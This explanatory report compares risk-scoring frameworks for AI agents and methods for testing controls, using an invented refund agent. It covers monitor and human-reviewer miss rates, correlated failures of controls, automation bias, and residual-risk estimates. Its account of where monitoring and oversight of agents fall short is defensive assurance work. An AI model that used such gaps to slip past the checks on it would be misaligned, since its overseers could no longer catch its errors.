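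CSIRO tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases. Twenty of these were reference cases with known risk ratings of high, medium or low. They came from real uses in the state government, examples in the EU AI Act and documented incidents. CSIRO reports that the framework consistently identified high-risk cases and matched the expected results, but gives no error rates.

Twenty cases are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if they were a random sample of government uses and the framework rated all of them correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater for high-risk uses, which matter most. If seven of the 20 cases were high-risk and the framework rated all seven correctly, it could still miss up to about a third of all high-risk uses, at the same confidence level.

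The other cases, more than 2,300, have no reported correct rating. They can show whether the layers disagree or whether the framework rates nearly everything high, but not how often its ratings are correct.

Testing the framework against reference cases is also somewhat circular, because the EU AI Act and incident databases supplied cases and were among the sources for the framework's dimensions. Agreement on those cases partly confirms that the designers turned their sources into rules correctly, but it doesn't show that uses with a high rating go on to cause more harm.

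Testing the logic also does not show whether two officials would give the same answers about the same system. CSIRO's usability tests with agency staff found less fatigue and more clarity, but that does not establish that officials' answers would agree. With automatic scoring, officials no longer choose the risk level, but they still have to decide whether the refund agent's data is "sensitive". The obvious next test would be to have pairs of officials assess the same systems separately and count how often their ratings differ.

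Two rules limit which systems agencies must assess. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that agencies don't have to reassess existing systems that haven't changed greatly. Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, reports that a later state policy requires agencies to register every use of AI, but to assess only those that registration shows need it. A mistake at registration could therefore mean that a risky use is never assessed with the 16 questions.

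### TrustX ARC

The New South Wales framework covers all kinds of AI, but several newer methods cover only agents. One of these, TrustX ARC, whose developers include staff of the Responsible AI Institute, scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of 12 dimensions. The table gives invented scores for the refund agent.

| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Refund agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
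| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 | Staff can intervene |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 | It decides single requests |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | Requests are separate |
| Action authority | Full power to carry out transactions | 3 | It pays refunds |
| System reach | Other domains or outside systems | 2 | It uses order records and the payment system |
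| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 3 | It deals with the public |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | It remembers the current conversation |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2 | The retailer can recover some payments |
| Control authority | Command of a fleet of agents | 1 | It works alone |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | It sees names and addresses |
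| Aggregation risk | Harm from combining data across sessions | 1 | It doesn't combine conversations |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or outside routes | 2 | It writes to customers through set channels |

The refund agent's scores total 22 and average 1.83 (22 ÷ 12). A system is low-risk only if every dimension scores 1. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and high-risk if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy is at level 5. The refund agent's average alone would make it medium-risk, but it is high-risk because it scores 3 on two dimensions, either of which would be enough.

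Under the rules as Liu and colleagues have written them, the highest score alone separates low from medium. They keep the average in the method for this purpose, but it never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and a single 2 already rules out "low".

Some scores in the table are debatable. Data protection law covers names and addresses, so another assessor might classify them as regulated data and give a score of 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, as their own examples show. They define transaction agents by their ability to carry out financial or commercial actions, yet give their sample transaction agent a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. A 3 would have made it high-risk instead of medium-risk.

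Liu and colleagues also give customer service agents that resolve tickets alone as an example of "autonomous agents", a type with a high rating. The refund agent fits both types, so the retailer can't take its rating from either type and has to score its own system, as they recommend. Their sample scores are illustrations based on typical deployments. They didn't test whether assessors agree or whether the ratings predict harm.

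The rubric has no dimension for opacity or redress, so an assessor who used it alone could describe the agent's payments well but miss much of what makes a wrongful refusal serious.

### GovTech Singapore's capability-based framework

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents another framework abbreviated ARC, the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, and a local university. It traces risks to an agent's components (such as its model and tools), its design (such as its access rights) and its capabilities, meaning the actions it can carry out by itself.

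Capabilities get special attention because a list of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Several search tools may do the same thing, while one tool for a code-sharing site may let an agent both read and change programs. Likewise, the retailer's payment tool may be able to issue store credit or change a customer's bank details as well as refund purchases.

The assessor looks up the risks linked to each component, design feature and capability, then rates each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. Only risks that reach the organisation's threshold on both scales require specific controls. In one hypothetical example, an agent that researches topics on the web starts with 38 possible risks, and 10 remain after this step. In another, an agent that writes and deploys simple web apps starts with 48, and 25 remain, partly because its owner sets a lower threshold.

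This method produces a list of problems to deal with, which is more useful to the people building the system than a single rating. But requiring minimum scores for both impact and likelihood can exclude a severe risk. The research agent's owner requires at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which would exclude a catastrophic harm with a likelihood of 3 but keep a moderate harm with a likelihood of 4. An organisation that adopts the method should probably keep every risk with the highest impact score. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work.

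### AURA's weighted score

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action an agent is about to take, so the agent can run the assessment while it works. A language model scores the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy and reversibility, and people can review the scores. In simplified form, the overall result is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × dimension score) ÷ sum of weights

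In the sample risk bands, the agent may carry out an action that scores below 30, takes precautions if the score is between 30 and 60, and refers anything higher to a person. An average can hide a serious problem, so the assessment also measures how unevenly the risk is spread. A low average with a wide spread calls for a review of the highest scores.

The refund agent's TrustX scores can illustrate the arithmetic, although AURA would normally use its own dimensions. If scores of 1, 2 and 3 are converted to 0, 0.5 and 1 and weighted equally, the AURA score is about 42, which is in the middle band. AURA's measure of concentration, 200 times the standard deviation, is about 69 out of 100. That would be a reason for the assessor to look beyond the 42 and find the two scores of 3.

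The only sample case is a web agent about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted site. The case scores 58, just below the threshold of 60 for referral to a person, so the agent confirms the email address and verifies the user before continuing. Satta Chiris and Mishra list fewer unintended registrations among the observed benefits but give no counts, and they report no comparison of scores with actual harm. Without that comparison, there is no particular reason to set the threshold at 60 instead of 55, which would have referred this case to a person.

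### Multiplying impact by autonomy

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for financial institutions:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact scores range from 1 to 10 and autonomy scores from 1 to 5. Each tool adds from 0.5 points for reading internal data to 5 points for irreversible actions such as wire transfers, up to a total of 20 points for all tools. The maximum risk score is 38, and the boundaries between the three tiers are 15.2 and 28.5.

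Multiplying impact by autonomy makes autonomy matter more when the stakes are higher. One more level of autonomy adds 6 points to the score of an agent with an impact of 10, but 1.2 points to that of an agent with an impact of 2. This is more plausible than adding impact and autonomy, which would raise the score of a harmless dashboard as much as that of a trading agent for the same increase in autonomy.

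The cap prevents a long list of harmless tools from determining the result. One simulated agent has 60 tools for reading internal data, which would add 30 points without the cap. With the cap, the agent scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. However, four tools for irreversible actions reach the same cap as 40 read-only ones, so the formula doesn't fully distinguish between having dangerous tools and having many tools.

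Suppose the refund agent has an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4, where staff see only the exceptions. Its order look-up adds 0.5 and its payment tool adds 5. The score is 0.6 × (5 × 4) + 0.4 × (0.5 + 5), or 14.2, which puts it in the lowest tier. With an impact of 6 it would score 16.6 and move to the middle tier, so the tier depends on a one-point judgment about impact.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their system in a simulation with 17 invented agents. The system blocked the right agents when one they depended on failed, and it detected simulated changes in an agent's reasoning. The simulation took the impact and autonomy scores as inputs, so it couldn't test whether the formula ranks real agents by danger.

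| Method | How it combines attributes | Refund agent | Testing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Rules, combinations and a score | Probably high | More than 2,400 cases, 20 with known ratings |
| TrustX ARC | Highest score | High | Illustrative scores for seven agent types |
| GovTech Singapore | Risks above two thresholds | No overall rating | Two hypothetical examples |
| AURA | Weighted average, with a measure of spread | Medium, about 42 of 100 | One sample case |
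| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact times autonomy, plus tools | Lowest tier, 14.2 of 38 | Simulation with 17 invented agents |

The refund agent can thus fall in the top or bottom tier depending on the method. Only New South Wales has compared its ratings with cases whose level was settled beforehand. The assessor should use the scores to look for problems systematically, but should not treat the tier alone as evidence that the agent is safe or dangerous.

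### Averaging or taking the maximum

Averaging the scores lets a good score in one dimension make up for a bad one in another. This is sometimes reasonable, since sensitive data is less of a worry in a system that cannot send it anywhere. But the refund agent's inability to command other agents improves its average score without making its payments any safer.

An assessor can also lower an average, but not a maximum, by adding dimensions with low scores. If the retailer added nine dimensions on which the refund agent scored 1, the agent's average would fall from 1.83 to 31 ÷ 21, or 1.48. Under a rule that used only the average, with TrustX's boundary of 1.5, the unchanged agent would go from medium to low.

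Using the maximum score has faults too. A system with twelve 2s is rated medium, while one with a single 3 and eleven 1s is rated high, although the first may well have more ways to cause harm. The tier also doesn't reflect partial improvements. If the retailer made every payment fully reversible and restricted what the agent could send, two scores would improve but the tier would stay the same.

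The Australian Government's tool also uses the highest rating, but for categories of harm, where the rule is easier to defend. An attribute such as regulated data or long-term memory isn't itself a harm, and it leads to one only as part of a pathway, usually together with other attributes. The New South Wales approach of looking for combinations therefore seems better than an average or a maximum, although someone has to identify the dangerous combinations first.

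An organisation that has only a set of scores can still use the maximum to decide whether a system needs a full assessment, because missing a danger at that stage is worse than doing some extra work. It can also use the average and the spread to help sort the systems that get a full assessment.

### Counting an attribute twice

An assessor can count autonomy twice within a single formula, as well as across the first and second stages. On Narayanan and Nagaraj's impact scale, an agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that acts on a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The difference between these scores already reflects autonomy, but the formula also multiplies by autonomy.

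Overestimating risk, even out of caution, distorts comparisons between systems and exaggerates the value of controls. For example, if autonomy has raised the rating twice, an approval step will appear to lower it twice.

One way to avoid counting an attribute twice is to assign it to a single stage beforehand, as CSIRO does by keeping autonomy out of the intrinsic dimensions. Another is to count attributes in the inherent rating and use the second stage only to explain that rating and choose what to change. This suits Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions, where autonomy is part of the first rating. Taking the highest score as the overall rating also avoids most of the problem, since counting a 3 twice still gives a 3. TrustX includes autonomy both as a dimension and as a level without inflating the result.

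Where the retailer has numbers, it can check whether changing an attribute would change the first-stage estimate. Lowering the payment limit from €200 to €50 would reduce the estimated €80,000 a year in wrong payments, so that estimate already accounts for the agent's authority. Giving refused customers a quick way to reach a clerk wouldn't change the estimated 500 wrongful refusals, but it would shorten the harm to each customer. The first-stage estimate doesn't account for redress, so the assessor should consider it here.

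### When nearly every agent is high-risk

A rule that rates a system high if it scores high on any dimension becomes stricter with each dimension added. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each of 12 independent dimensions, the chance of at least one 3 would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Real attributes tend to occur together, which would lower the figure, but Liu and colleagues' examples also skew towards high ratings. Four of their seven types of agent are rated high and none is rated low. Even a simple assistant that answers questions is rated medium, because it remembers the conversation and may read internal documents.

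Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their rule is too restrictive and might discourage useful products. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build protections. They think stricter governance will lead to better innovation in the long run.

That is a fair answer to the worry about innovation, but attention is still scarce. TrustX's top tier may require outside validation, continuous monitoring and board approval. If most of a company's agents are in that tier, the board will probably approve them quickly, including any that need a long discussion.

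The refund agent shows how hard it can be to move a system out of the top tier. The retailer could lower the agent's action authority to 2 by having it prepare refunds for clerks to pay. But it would still score 3 for blast radius, because handling customers' requests means dealing with the public. A chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours would also score 3 for that reason.

An organisation can reduce this crowding by letting only a few dimensions, such as irreversible actions, put a system in the top tier on their own, or by requiring a dangerous combination of attributes. It would have to choose these criteria before rating any system, or project teams will argue for whichever exception suits them. Alternatively, it can keep the rule and rank the systems within the top tier by the size of the harms on their pathways. For the refund agent, this would draw attention to the 500 wrongful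 refusals, and the most useful change might be the quick route to a clerk, which wouldn't alter any of the 12 scores.

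## Testing whether controls work

Quick access to a clerk would help refused customers, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying for goods that nobody returned. Suppose the retailer adds two controls against wrong payments. One is an order-record check, a program that compares each payment with the order and the record of returned goods. The other is a human reviewer who can stop a payment before the bank sends it. This example uses invented test results for both.

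The assessor should not lower the risk rating just because these controls exist. If the assessor wrongly assumes the check works, the residual rating will be too low, and the retailer may drop other safeguards as a result.

### Four levels of assurance

A form with one box for "control in place" can't distinguish a control that somebody has tested from one that somebody has only installed. In R-BED, Srivastava separates four levels:

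| Level | What the assessor needs to show | Order-record check |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The control exists and is on record | The check is switched on |
| Designed | A review found that it works outside the model's judgment, that the model can't avoid it, and that it fails safely | It runs on the payment server, and payments stop if it crashes |
| Observed | It met thresholds fixed in advance, in tests under stated conditions | It stopped 299 of 299 deliberately wrong payments, against a limit of 1% |
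| Verified | An independent party verified the test evidence | Someone outside the refund project examined the test and its results |

The levels are cumulative, so if the check missed its threshold in the tests, it would stay at "designed". An instruction in the agent's prompt never to pay without a return record would not even reach "designed", because it depends on the model following it. For a control against a high-consequence harm, Srivastava requires "observed" and expects "verified".

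The ladder is one author's proposal, and nobody has tested it. We don't know whether two assessors would put the same control on the same level, or whether verified controls fail less often than designed ones. The assessor should always report the threshold with the level, because a check tested against a limit of 10% and one tested against 0.1% can both be "observed". An organisation can still use the four words without adopting the rest of R-BED, and they are an improvement on "in place".

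### How many clean tests are enough

If a control fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. An order-record check that missed 1% of wrong payments would stop 299 in a row only about 5% of the time. Stopping 299 in a row is therefore good evidence that the true miss rate is below 1%.

To find the limit for any number of clean trials, the assessor chooses a confidence level c, sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − c, and solves for p:

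upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the results are:

| Clean trials | Failure rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes about ten times as many trials. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer.

The retailer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of wrong payments get past the check. This is an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower, but the retailer can't record it as zero.

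The retailer has to choose the acceptable limit before the test. Otherwise it could run 29 trials, see no failures and decide that 10% was good enough all along. In Srivastava's invented example, a control blocked all 25 forbidden refunds in a first test, but the upper limit was 13.7% and the threshold was 10%. The claim that the control worked stayed "unresolved". After the fictional team added an independent control on the server, a new test with 60 clean trials brought the limit down to 6.0%. (These limits come from two-sided intervals, so they are slightly higher than the formula gives.)

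If the check had missed one of the 299 wrong payments, the upper limit on its miss rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%, and the retailer would need 473 trials with no more than one miss to get back to 1%. Even a good check that lets through only 0.5% of wrong payments has a 78% chance of missing at least one in 299. The retailer should therefore plan a larger test that allows for a few misses, if it can.

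The file should list every test run, including the failed ones, because a clean result obtained by repeating the test is weak evidence that the check works. A check that misses 1% of cases has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts.

### Whether the test resembles real use

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the control will handle in use. If all 299 wrong payments involved the same duplicated order, the result would be convincing evidence about duplicated orders but almost no evidence about partial returns.

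*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives an example of trials that are not fully independent. A test produced 140 briefs without an error, which would put an upper limit of 2.1% on the error rate if each brief counted as a separate trial. But the briefs were based on only 20 packets of material, and the paper calls it generous to count them separately. If all the briefs from one packet were right or wrong together, the test would amount to 20 trials, and the upper limit would be about 14%.

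An overall limit can also hide a control's weakness against one kind of error. If the retailer split its 299 wrong payments evenly among four kinds of error, each kind would get about 75 trials, and the limit for any one kind would be about 4%. Such a weakness matters most for fraud, because others copy whatever works.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, and *Counting the Bandages* warns that tests using them can overstate detection rates. The paper's planned comparison with natural errors failed because there were none to check. The retailer has an advantage because it can build test cases from wrong payments its clerks actually made.

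The test also has to include valid refunds, because a check that blocked every payment would stop all 299 wrong ones. Such a check would also add to the 500 customers a year whom the agent already wrongly refuses, so the retailer should set a limit on blocked valid payments too.

### Comparing results with the control on and off

Some wrong payments would fail even without the check, for example because the customer's account is closed. If the retailer tests only with the check on, it may credit the check with stopping these payments. It can avoid this by running the same cases in a test copy with the check on and then off.

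Srivastava gives a hypothetical result in which 12 of 40 failures (30%) led to harm with the control off, and 1 of 80 (1.25%) did with it on. The second rate is about 0.04 times the first, so the control seems to prevent about 96% of the harm.

The tests are small, however, so both rates could be inaccurate. The lower bound of the 95% interval for the first rate is about 16.6%, and the upper bound for the second is about 6.8%. Dividing 6.8% by 16.6% gives 0.41, so a cautious assessor would assume the control prevents 59% of the harm. The gap between 96% and 59% is due entirely to the size of the test, and more trials would narrow it.

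The comparison measures the control's effect only if nothing else differs between the two tests. If the retailer ran the "off" test in March and the "on" test in June, after its supplier had updated the model, it couldn't tell whether the control or the update had changed the results.

### When two controls fail together

In a separate test with the order-record check switched off, the human reviewer misses 20% of the deliberately wrong payments. We treat that figure as exact for now, though a figure from a real test would need its own upper limit.

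If the check misses at most 1% and the reviewer misses 20%, it is tempting to multiply:

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%

That is correct only if the two controls fail independently. The payments that the check misses might be exactly the ones that the reviewer also misses, and then 1% of wrong payments would get past both. When nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance that both controls fail lies between two limits, which Srivastava takes from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

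max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(a, b)

Here a and b are the two failure rates. For the refund agent, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1%, the same as for the check alone. Without evidence of independence, the retailer therefore can't claim any extra protection from the reviewer. The fivefold difference between 0.2% and 1% carries over directly into the estimate of the remaining loss.

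The check and the reviewer could both fail because of the same wrong record. Suppose a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, and the records then show a return that never happened. The check finds a matching record and lets the payment through, and the reviewer opens the same record and agrees. Controls can also fail together because they share code, a supplier or login credentials.

The retailer needs to know how often the reviewer misses payments that the check has also missed, a rate that may well be higher than 20%. It can't get this rate from the existing tests, because the check missed none of the 299 payments. The retailer could put false return records into a test copy so that the check fails, then count how many of those payments the reviewer stops. If the reviewer still misses only 20%, the figure of 0.2% is reasonable for that kind of failure. If the reviewer misses nearly all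 of them, the retailer should use 1%.

Giving the reviewer other evidence, such as the weight of the returned parcel, could also make the controls less dependent on each other. This would probably help more than adding a second reviewer who looks at the same screen.

### Alerts that have to lead to action

Some controls don't block anything. The daily report of unusual payments only helps if someone reads it, acts in time and manages to stop the loss. Srivastava breaks this down into three probabilities and multiplies them:

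share of failures contained = chance of detection × chance of acting in time once detected × chance of stopping the harm once someone acts

Suppose the first probability, that the monitor detects a failure, is between 70% and 90%, and the other two are each between 60% and 80%. Multiplying the three shows that the monitor contains between 25% and 58% of failures. A supplier that advertises "90% detection" is reporting only the first probability.

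A control can detect fraud without preventing the loss. If a fraud ring submits 400 false claims in one weekend and staff find them all in Monday's report, the detection rate is 100%, but the money may already have been paid out.

Multiplying the factors gives the share of failures contained. This equals the share of harm prevented only if the monitor catches harmful and harmless failures equally often. If it mostly flags small, odd-looking payments that would have done no harm, the result overstates how much harm the monitor prevents.

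The retailer can test the whole sequence by planting a burst of false claims in a test system and timing the response. Even ten successes in ten such drills would show only that the success rate is at least 69%, by Srivastava's calculation.

### Measuring human reviewers

Organisations often treat a person's involvement as a safeguard in itself. Srivastava credits human oversight only after a test with planted errors at a realistic workload. The main measures are:

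- how many planted errors the reviewer catches
- how often the reviewer approves recommendations that the testers know are wrong
- how often the reviewer rejects correct ones
- how long the reviewer spends on each case, and how many cases there are
- how quickly a problem reaches someone who can deal with it
- whether the reviewer has the power to block or reverse the action

If the refund reviewer can only comment after the payment has gone out, review doesn't prevent wrong payments, even if the reviewer spots every error. Very short review times combined with almost total approval suggest that the reviewer isn't really checking.

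A test can easily understate a reviewer's real workload. A reviewer who misses 20% of wrong payments in a session with 30 cases may miss more when handling nearly 1,000 requests a week. People are also more careful when they know they are being tested, so it is better to mix the planted errors into the ordinary queue. Srivastava concedes that this kind of measurement is costly and that people can game it.

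A reviewer also can't catch errors that never reach the queue. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, makes this point about the rules that decide which outputs go to a person. Its experiment covered one task and one model, and did not test the reviewers. In the refund example, the 20% miss rate holds only if the reviewer sees every payment. If only half of the wrong payments reach the reviewer, who stops 80% of those, review stops 40% of all wrong payments.

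Plans for using AI often assume a figure for how well people will perform. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on food benefits in the United States, in which AI flags possible payment errors and staff correct them. The simulation assumed that staff correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. When AI-flagged review was combined with ordinary review, 24 jurisdictions reached the target if staff corrected 60% of these errors, and 27 did if staff corrected 100%. Varying the AI's detection rate over the same range changed the number from 25 to 27.

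In that simulation, staff performance mattered about as much as the AI's performance. An agency that tests its AI thoroughly but only guesses how well its staff will perform has tested only part of the control. The agency also pays for the time reviewers spend on failed corrections.

### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment on one cause, a mistaken belief about how often the AI is wrong. The reviewers appear to have been language models with instructions, not people. About 30% of the drafts they reviewed contained errors, and they could look up facts before passing a brief to a client.

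When the experimenters told the reviewers the true error rate, all 40 reviews included at least one look-up, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they told the reviewers that the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no look-up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs.

The misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. The experiment counted each wrong figure as 600 minutes lost, so the average loss per draft was 0.225 × 600, or 135 minutes. The entire effect came from the reviewers no longer looking for errors, as their ability to spot them had not declined.

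These results can't provide a miss rate for human staff, but they suggest a test that the retailer could run with its own reviewers. It could tell one group that only 2% of requests lead to a wrong payment and give the other group no figure. The statement would be true, but it might still lead people to check less. *Counting the Bandages* also cites work on AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored detection, while warning the reviewer about it did not.

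*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises three older studies of how people respond to automated recommendations. In a 1999 aviation study, participants followed recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Research from 2018 found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. The Kentucky result is a reason to repeat the measurement, because reviewers' behaviour in the first month may not last.

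AI can also help reviewers work faster and more accurately. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review court cases in which the defendant never responded. These reviewers check whether the claim meets a list of legal requirements. With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 6.0%, and the time per requirement fell by more than 25%. Reviewers who used it raised fewer false alarms, with no sign that they overlooked more real problems.

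A reviewer's decisions can improve on average even if the reviewer sometimes follows a wrong suggestion. The retailer should therefore measure its reviewer's accuracy separately for cases where the agent is right and cases where it is wrong. If 2% of the payments were wrong, a reviewer who approved everything would be 98% accurate without stopping any of the wrong payments.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for an assessor, such as whether the interface helps to reduce the bias and whether more than one person oversees each case. These questions are useful for assessing design, but an employer could answer "yes" to all of them and still not know how many wrong recommendations its recruiters approve.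 On Srivastava's ladder, the answers could support "designed" but not "observed".

### What regulators said about human review in 2026

A human "in the loop" approves each decision, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. In 2026, people in and around financial regulation began to doubt that keeping a human in the loop could work for AI agents.

In February, some members of a Bank of England discussion group said that keeping a human in the loop might become increasingly strained as firms adopt agents, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Participants in separate meetings raised a similar concern, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026). These were participants' views, not the Bank's policy.

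*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets global standards, suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" and that firms might need more sophisticated governance, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

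In its final guidance in October, the FSB nevertheless called for more human oversight in higher-risk uses of agents. It said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

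These positions are compatible. A person who must approve 50,000 refunds a year will probably stop reading them, but they might examine 500 carefully. The retailer could require approval only when, for example, a customer makes a fifth claim in a month. It would then have to test the trigger as well as the reviewer, since a wrong payment that doesn't set off the trigger gets no human review.

These statements are informed judgments about workload and speed, and none includes a measured miss rate. The retailer's own test with planted errors would be better evidence about its reviewer.

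### What developers of agents can test

Companies that build agents often lack the methods to produce this kind of evidence. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) held interviews of about an hour with 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had worked on reducing the risks of their agents. Each developer picked one risk their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of it, with the causes and the controls meant to prevent them on one side, and the consequences and the controls meant to limit them on the other.

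Fourteen of the developers described checks on whether the agent had completed its task correctly, 11 filtered the data going into or out of the agent, and nine restricted which data and tools it could use. Seven had people confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions.

Ten of the 35 had difficulty assessing risk. They lacked examples with known right answers, or had only general benchmarks that didn't fit their product. One developer of a legal and compliance agent said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct". Without known answers, a team can't count failures, so it can't do any of the calculations above. The refund agent is easier to assess because the retailer can usually find out whether a customer returned the goods.

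Thirteen developers said that mature controls for agents did not exist yet, and six acknowledged that their controls reduced a risk without removing it. One called a disclaimer about possible mistakes "a crappy solution". Other obstacles were the engineering work that controls require, which 22 developers mentioned, and the possibility that controls could make the agent perform worse or do less, which 12 mentioned.

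Lee and colleagues interviewed people at a single company and chose developers who had experience with risk, so developers elsewhere may be less prepared, though firms with simpler agents may have an easier job. They counted what developers said, so their results don't show how often the developers' controls failed.

Seventeen developers worried that the controls were themselves inconsistent. Many used language models, for instance to judge another model's output, and so could give different answers to the same case. One developer called such a control "another point of failure".

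A model that checks another model may share its weaknesses. If the refund agent's supplier offered a second model to approve the first one's payments, both might misread the same unusual receipt. The retailer should measure how often the second model approves payments that the first got wrong, and shouldn't multiply the two error rates until it has. Where a fixed rule can do the job, it is usually the better control, because a program that compares the payment with the order record is easier to test and gives the same result for the same input.

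## Estimating residual risk and deciding whether to accept it

According to the retailer's tests, the order-record check lets through at most 1% of wrong payments, and the human reviewer misses 20%. Without these two controls, the invented refund agent would make 1,000 wrong payments a year, costing the retailer €80,000. The assessor still has to use these figures to estimate the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether the retailer should accept it.

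### Four ways to estimate what remains

An assessor can estimate residual risk by rating the risk again with the same matrix used for the inherent rating. In the Australian Government's tool, the officer lists every risk that was medium or high before controls, summarises the controls, explains how they changed the rating, and then chooses an overall residual rating. The Digital Transformation Agency sets no rule for how far a control may lower a rating. The officer's summary may also include controls that the agency has yet to apply, so a fraud screen that has not been bought could help an AI use get a low rating.

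Another method is to subtract points for controls:

residual score = inherent score − credit for controls

If the assessor has measured the controls, multiplication is possible:

residual loss = inherent loss × share of failures that get past the controls

The fourth method uses the same multiplication but takes a cautious value for each uncertain factor, so the result is an upper bound rather than a best guess. Srivastava requires the assessor to record residual risk either as an upper bound or as an explicit statement that no estimate is possible, and never to leave it at zero by default.

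The four methods give very different answers for the refund agent's wrong payments:

| Method | Calculation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same matrix | Almost certain, insignificant | Medium, as before |
| Subtraction | €80,000 less 15% | €68,000 |
| Multiplication | €80,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 | €160 |
| Upper bound | €80,000 × 0.01 | At most €800 |

The matrix rating stays at medium even though the loss has fallen by 99%. The retailer can still expect up to ten wrong payments a year, so at least one is almost certain, and the pilot version of the Australian matrix has no low rating in the "almost certain" row.

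The 15% comes from a Canadian tool that deducts it from questionnaire points, not from euros, so the €68,000 only illustrates the method. The weakness of a fixed deduction is that it stays the same however well a control works. The retailer would get the same 15% for a check that stopped half of all wrong payments.

The €160 estimate obtained by multiplication is valid only if the check and the reviewer fail independently, which nobody has shown. Multiplication would also wrongly give a residual risk of zero if the assessor used the check's observed miss rate of 0 in 299.

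The upper bound of €800 avoids both problems because it uses the 1% limit and assumes the reviewer prevents no losses. It is the best of the four figures, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that 2% of requests lead to a wrong payment. If that rate came from a test of only 200 requests, the true rate could be as high as 5%, which would raise the bound to €2,000. The second is that the payments the check misses are of average size. If each were for the full €200, the bound would rise to €5,000. Even that would be a small loss for this retailer, so its conclusion about ordinary wrong payments doesn't depend on the exact figure.

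### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials to make them. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 106 questions:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
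| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the tool leaves the raw impact score unchanged. At 80% or more, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the system's impact level. Level I (hardly any impact) covers results up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above that.

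A system with a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, is at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, or 79%, its score doesn't change and it stays at Level III. A 62nd point brings mitigation to just over 80%, which lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II.

The level determines which safeguards the government's directive on automated decisions requires. Higher levels require more demanding peer review and more human involvement. A department that reports many safeguards may therefore be required to provide fewer.

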